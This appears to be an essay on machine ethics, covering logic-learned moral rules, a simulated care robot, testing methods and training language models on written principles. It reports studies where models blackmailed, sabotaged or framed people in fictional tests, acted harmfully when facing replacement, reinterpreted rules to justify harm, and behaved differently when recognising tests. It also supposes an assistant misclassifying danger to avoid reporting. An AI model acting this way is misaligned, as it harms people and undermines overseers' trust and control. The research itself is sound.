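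Agents that learn by trial and error face the same difficulty. In *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Rößler (2025) trained agents to learn the meaning of relations such as "left of" while playing two Atari games, with hints from language models. These agents performed as well as, and sometimes better than, agents given hand-written definitions. Rößler also reports that the method reduced mismatches between a concept's name and its learned meaning. But objects in these games are clearly drawn in fixed colours, which makes "left of" much easier to learn than a concept such as "refused".

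### A care robot and two ethicists

The Andersons' robot shows that a physical machine can run a learned principle and use it to choose its actions. Their evaluation of the principles, the Ethical Turing Test, consisted of multiple-choice questions, so it did not test whether a robot would recognise a refusal in somebody's bedroom.

In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) asked ethicists to judge a care robot's behavior over time, though only in simulation. The robot reminds a resident to take medicine, but the resident keeps postponing or acknowledging the reminders and never takes it. The robot can remind the resident again, record the missed dose for later review, or alert a care worker immediately. A hand-written rule requires an alert if the resident acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine.

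The robot may break this rule only when similar past cases, judged by a care practitioner with over ten years of experience, support the exception. The exception must also fit the robot's "character", which is its settings for how much weight to give autonomy and wellbeing and how much risk to accept. The robot keeps the practitioner's judgments as individual cases, whereas an ILP system would turn them into new rules.

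Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters in six situations, which varied in how important the medicine was and how many doses the resident had already missed. Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Only one of the 48 ratings was below 3, for a robot that kept asking a resident to take a medicine of little importance, such as a painkiller.

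When a resident missed a third dose of something like blood pressure medicine, all four robots behaved identically, alerting the care worker at the same moment. The ethicists rated them as follows.

| Robot's character | First ethicist | Second ethicist |
|---|---|---|
| values autonomy, avoids risk | 5 | 3 |
| values autonomy, accepts risk | 5 | 3 |
| balanced | 4 | 4 |
| values wellbeing, accepts risk | 5 | 5 |

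The second ethicist explained that the two robots that valued autonomy should have acted more in character, even if that meant overriding the practitioner's opinion. This is a reasonable answer, since Ramanayake and Nallur had asked the ethicists to take the robot's character into account. But the rating then combines whether the alert was right with whether it suited the robot, and the resident would presumably care more about whether it was right.

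The two ethicists gave the same rating in 12 of the 24 comparisons and differed by one point in 10 more. That is fairly close agreement, but two people are too few to represent ethicists in general. The robot's exceptions also came from a single practitioner.

The simulation also avoids most grounding problems. The simulator reports to the robot whether the resident has taken the medicine. It adds half a point for autonomy when the robot only records a missed dose, which assumes that the resident meant to miss it. A resident with dementia may have forgotten. In MedEthEx, whether a refusal was fully autonomous could decide the case, but this robot has no predicate for that distinction. Ramanayake and Nallur say that they deliberately simplified the dilemma and do not intend the system for real use.

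### Testing without an answer key

Nobody has a list of correct answers to moral questions, but many questions about a robot's behaviour are factual, such as whether a child was in the kitchen or, usually, whether a patient said no. Testers can measure how often each predicate is right without an ethical theory, by comparing its outputs with people's labels of recordings from real homes. It will be harder to agree on definitions for open-textured predicates, but disagreement among the labellers would also be a useful result.

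The choice of action can be tested separately. The eldercare robot's ten perceptions allow 1,024 combinations. A computer can list what the robot would do in each, drop the impossible ones (such as a battery that is both low and full), and give ethicists the rest to review.

Some tests work even if the ethicists disagree about what the robot should do. The robot's response to a refused dose should not depend on the patient's accent. If it notifies someone when a patient refuses a fairly important medicine, it should also do so for a vital one when everything else is the same. These tests catch inconsistency, but a robot could pass them all and still make the wrong decisions.

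To find missing predicates, testers could show one group of judges the robot's list of perceptions and another group the recording. If the first group approves of a warning but the second objects because the patient was obviously in pain, the vocabulary lacks a predicate for pain.

Dargasz points out that machine ethics has no shared benchmarks and no standard for what a benchmark should contain. Researchers tend to build test worlds that suit their own methods. The vegan version of Pac-Man contains only prohibitions, so it cannot test whether an agent would make an effort to help someone. The public civility game includes a duty to act, but its world is tiny.

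Dargasz's bridge world has adjustable settings, but its people follow a few fixed rules and it covers only two duties. She suggests making the people less predictable and adding more kinds of duty, animals, and a second robot. If only one of the robots can reach a swimmer without pushing someone off the bridge, that robot should go.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Dargasz objects to scoring her robot by its results. It saved fewer people when they drowned faster, but she does not think that made it less ethical, since it had the same reason to try to save them. She would check whether the robot's rules capture what matters in the situation and whether its actions follow from those rules.

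Testing a robot's reasons is fair to one that tries a rescue and fails through bad luck. But a robot with excellent rules can still act on wrong information, as Dargasz's robot did when its collision predictor missed a person on the bridge. The test therefore also has to cover the information the robot acted on, which means storing the sensor data and the value of every predicate along with the action.

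An agent can also act correctly for the wrong reason, like the robot that might be reacting to height instead of to children. To check, testers need situations in which the right reason and the suspected wrong one lead to different actions, such as a short grandmother asking for the bread knife. Changing a rule can also separate the two reasons. The oven gloves exposed the swapped predicates because `sharp` and `hot` required different actions for the first time.

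Testers can only separate the reasons they have thought of, so it helps to involve people who know the setting. For example, a nurse may know that one patient always says no before she says yes. Dargasz leaves open who is entitled to act as the moral judge, and whoever takes that role will also influence which situations are tested.

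## Does this approach carry over to language models?

Suppose the household robot runs on a language model that its maker has trained on the sentence "Don't give a child anything dangerous unless an adult is supervising." The sentence expresses the same exception as the robot's clauses and is easier to read. But when a program executes clauses, they determine the decision, so the same facts always lead to the same conclusion. If someone deletes the exception, the robot hands over the knife from then on. A language model decides using billions of numerical weights, which training on the sentence has adjusted. If the family deletes the sentence, the robot behaves as before until someone retrains it. If the robot gives a child a knife, nobody can trace the decision to a faulty line.

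The maker could also put the sentence in the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Edits to the sentence would then take effect immediately, but the weights would still determine how the model applies it.

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a document of this kind for its model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) describe a 20,000-word text that Anthropic uses in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Jahn and colleagues object that such training from written principles still relies on opaque neural reasoning and provides no transparent justification.

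One great advantage of written principles is that nobody has to supply predicates. The sales chatbot's rules could not settle whether a true but selective claim about slimming tea was misleading. A language model can apply the word "misleading" as it stands to a sales pitch that nobody foresaw.

### What training on principles achieves

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how much such training changes a model's behavior. They used fictional situations in which the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of runs. They then trained copies of it on different sets of example conversations, whose sizes are given in tokens (words or parts of words).

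| Additional training | Size in tokens | Misaligned runs |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| an AI turns down similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| the same, with ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | about 3% |
| more of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| an AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| the same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | – | 19% |

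Showing the right action thousands of times helped much less than showing it together with reasons. The advice data are the most striking, because the AI in them faces no temptation and takes no action. The benefit of including reasons is broadly what Dargasz would expect, since her robot also learns from reasons and not just verdicts. But her robot stores each reason as a clause, while Claude's reasons are absorbed into its weights, where they can't be read directly. The reasoning in these data was also the explanation the AI gave to users, so the results do not show that the model now acts for the reasons it gives.

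In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, but nobody could have predicted the 19% by reading the constitution. If a program executed a rule against blackmail, the rule would fail only when the program didn't recognise blackmail. That could happen often, since a blackmailer can write "I'd hate for your wife to hear about this" without making an explicit threat.

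A model can also learn the constitution without adopting it. After this training, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and a gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. But models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they were not merely reciting it.

Good results on a test can also mislead. Training on situations that resembled the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Lindsey (2026), writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, is more pessimistic about alignment training in general, saying that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.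 This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many data sets and found a few that carried over well. They worked mostly on small and medium-sized models and say that they lack systematic evidence about larger ones. Someone who trains a model on a new principle should therefore expect it to generalise poorly until tests show otherwise.

Those tests can never be complete, because nobody can list every conversation the way a person can check every situation the household program distinguishes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges this limit in testing against the company's own written principles, and adds that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In one study, models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Anthropic has developed a search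 for categories of ordinary requests on which a model often breaks one of its principles. This finds failures that a fixed list of questions would miss, but it cannot prove that none are left.

Reading a model's account of its reasoning is becoming a less reliable check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

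### Do explanations help more than extra rules?

Two different rules can fit the same examples, as they did with the verdicts on sales slogans. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show the same ambiguity in language models and a way to resolve it. They first trained two copies of a small model on different documents about cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the speaker expressed these preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

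So a written explanation can determine which value a model learns when the examples fit more than one. ILP systems often choose between rules that fit the examples by preferring shorter ones, and a moral explanation is surely a better guide than brevity. But an ILP system prints the rule it chose, while Li and colleagues had to question their models about art and politics to find out which value each had learned.

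They also tested two larger models in a simulated company, where the model handles email and comes across information that it may be replaced. Training the models on documents about a set of principles, and then on example conversations, cut harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, cut it to 48% and 14%. This gap may close with enough data, as it did for one of the models.

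In one comparison, Li and colleagues wrote five rules in three versions: bare, with explanations of the values behind them, and with many detailed subrules. Models that had studied the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify a harmful act, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse. In one model, the rate of misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In the other, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

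Logical rules seem to avoid this failure, because a program that executes a clause cannot reinterpret it. But the failure may return if a language model decides whether the clause's predicates are true.

### Delphi and its hybrid

Before developers trained models on written principles, some researchers tried to teach a language model ethics from verdicts alone. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, which learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, the 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments mentioned earlier. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) traces those judgments to five existing data sets about everyday situations. Users could type any act into Delphi and receive a label and a short verdict in words.

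With that much data, Delphi could answer almost any question, but it contained no principles that a person could read. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* therefore had to infer from its answers which moral theory it was closest to. This required questions on which the theories disagree. Utilitarians and deontologists would both say that killing four people is worse than killing one, but they differ on whether killing one is acceptable when it saves the four.

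In *Investigating Machine Moral Judgement Through the Delphi Experiment* (2025), Jiang and colleagues combined Delphi with symbolic moral reasoning. According to Jahn and colleagues, the hybrid was more consistent and made fewer mistakes in scenarios designed to mislead it, and its constraint graphs made its judgments easier to interpret. If Delphi judged it rude for a nurse to interrupt a patient but acceptable for a surgeon, a constraint requiring the same verdict for the same act would expose the contradiction. The constraint would not show which verdict to change, so a system could become consistent by allowing both to interrupt. And if every judgment about nurses had the same bias, comparing those judgments with one another would not reveal it.

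*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) makes this distinction in its full title, which adds that rewarding language models for their own moral arguments makes them "decisive but pliable". In the paper's experiments, the language model Gemma-4 31B extracts dilemmas from a text and translates them for Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true. The model declares true-or-false variables for the facts, then writes one statement for each of two competing duties.

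The instructions tell the model to make the two duties mutually exclusive where possible, for instance as X and "not X". Z3 can prove that these conflict, but the proof is poor evidence of a real dilemma, because the model was asked to write a conflict. Suppose a therapist has to protect both a patient's safety and the patient's privacy. If the model encodes this as "report" and "not report", there is no way to satisfy both duties, but there may be one if it also includes the option of asking the patient for permission to call a relative. Z3 cannot add that option if the model leaves it out of the translation.

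### Drafting rules and supplying predicates

It is safer to let a language model draft rules that a separate program then tests. *ALBI* (2026) does this for ILP in general but doesn't apply it to ethics. It cites an analysis by Gandarela and colleagues, who found that language models induce simple logical theories well but have trouble with long chains of predicates and formal consistency. ALBI therefore has the model propose rules, while a logic engine tests them and uses each failure to narrow the search.

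For example, the household rule "someone asked and no child is present" failed because it did not cover the requested cup. Adding conditions cannot make it cover the cup, so the program can discard all those longer rules without testing them.

A language model also contributes knowledge that the verdicts lack. In the household example, the only objection to the rule that refused a cup to an adult alone in the house was its length. A language model would probably never propose such a rule. People can't inspect how the model judges what is plausible, and those judgments may include prejudices like those in Delphi's data. But the family can read and test the rule themselves, so they don't have to trust the model that drafted it.

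Language models can help just as much with vocabulary, which limited almost every system described so far. If the grandmother complains that the robot refused her a butter knife, a model can suggest the predicate `blunt` and apply it to everything in the kitchen drawer within minutes. *ADVENT* (2026) uses language models to invent predicates for ILP automatically. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) uses them to rename predicates in logic programs, which could make a label like `a_5` from the corridor experiment readable. But if a model wrongly renames `a_5` as `door_open`, a reader will think she understands the rule, when the original label would have shown her that she didn't.

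Law is a natural place to try this approach because courts state which facts they relied on. *XAI-LAW* (2026) presents a logic programming tool for modelling, explaining and learning legal decisions. Somebody has to turn a judgment's text into facts before an ILP system can learn from it, and a language model can now do much of that work. A lawyer can compare the extracted facts with the judgment, which is much easier than deciding whether an opaque model would rule correctly in the next case.

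### From a message to a predicate

A deployed agent needs its predicates immediately, and nobody can check each one before it acts. GRACE's hypothetical therapy assistant has to derive `sensitive`, `wish` and `foreseeable_harm` from what the patient types. This is easy if the patient writes, "I will hurt myself." If the patient writes, "I've given my dog to my sister and I won't need next week's appointment," a list of keywords would miss the warning, but a good language model would probably recognise it.

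If the model misses it too, `foreseeable_harm` stays unproved, the rule about reporting never applies, and the guard approves doing nothing. Every clause works as intended, and the explanation cites only the clauses that applied. This is the grounding problem again, but the mistake is now a misjudgment of meaning, made inside the part of the system that nobody can inspect.

Designers can give the model a definition, such as "harm is foreseeable if a careful therapist would be seriously worried", but this is another written principle, and the model's weights determine how it applies. The hybrid has therefore moved written principles into the predicates rather than eliminated them. Policy misuse could move there too. A model that is supposed to keep patients in conversation, and that also supplies the predicates, could avoid an unwelcome report without breaking any rule by classifying the danger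 as unforeseeable. The patient's wording can also influence the predicates, for example if he says he is only describing a character in a novel.

Still, the step that can't be inspected is now much smaller. "Was this patient at risk?" is a narrower question than "What should the assistant do?", and therapists can label a sample of messages to measure how often the model gets it right. Designers can use a separate model for the predicates, one that takes no part in the conversation, and record which words it based each answer on. Such a hybrid suits actions that are few and serious, like calling an ambulance or passing on someone's address. It suits ordinary conversation less well, because there the assistant's action is itself text. To check whether a reply protects the patient's location, the guard has to interpret the reply, which requires another predicate from another opaque model.

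### GRACE around a language model

Dargasz released guardiance, a language-model implementation of GRACE, in a version dated January 2026. Jahn and colleagues cite it as a proof of concept for the design. They are building a full open-source version and plan to measure how much the moral guidance slows the agent down or makes it worse at its task, how reliably the agent follows its norms, and how good its justifications are. Until they do, there is no basis for saying that an executed moral module makes a language model behave better than training on principles does.

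The design allows the moral module to pass its reasons to the language model along with the list of permitted actions. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest this is worth doing, though they tested explanations in training, not in instructions given during a conversation.

Misread messages also make it harder to learn from corrections. When the moral judge objects, GRACE's moral module works out whether its list of permitted actions was wrong or the other modules failed to keep to it. Suppose the patient with the dog also asks the assistant not to contact anyone, and the model misses the danger. The module permits only honoring that request, so the assistant does nothing. The judge objects that the harm was foreseeable and that the assistant should have reported it.

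The list was wrong, so the module revises its rules. It already has the rule about reporting, so it only moves that rule above the others that applied, including the one about the patient's wishes. A reading error has now changed the assistant's moral priorities, and the assistant will still miss the next such message. The judge's objection includes the fact that mattered, so the module could first check whether it had recorded that fact. If it hadn't, the correction should become a new training example for the model that reads the messages, and the ranking should stay as it was.
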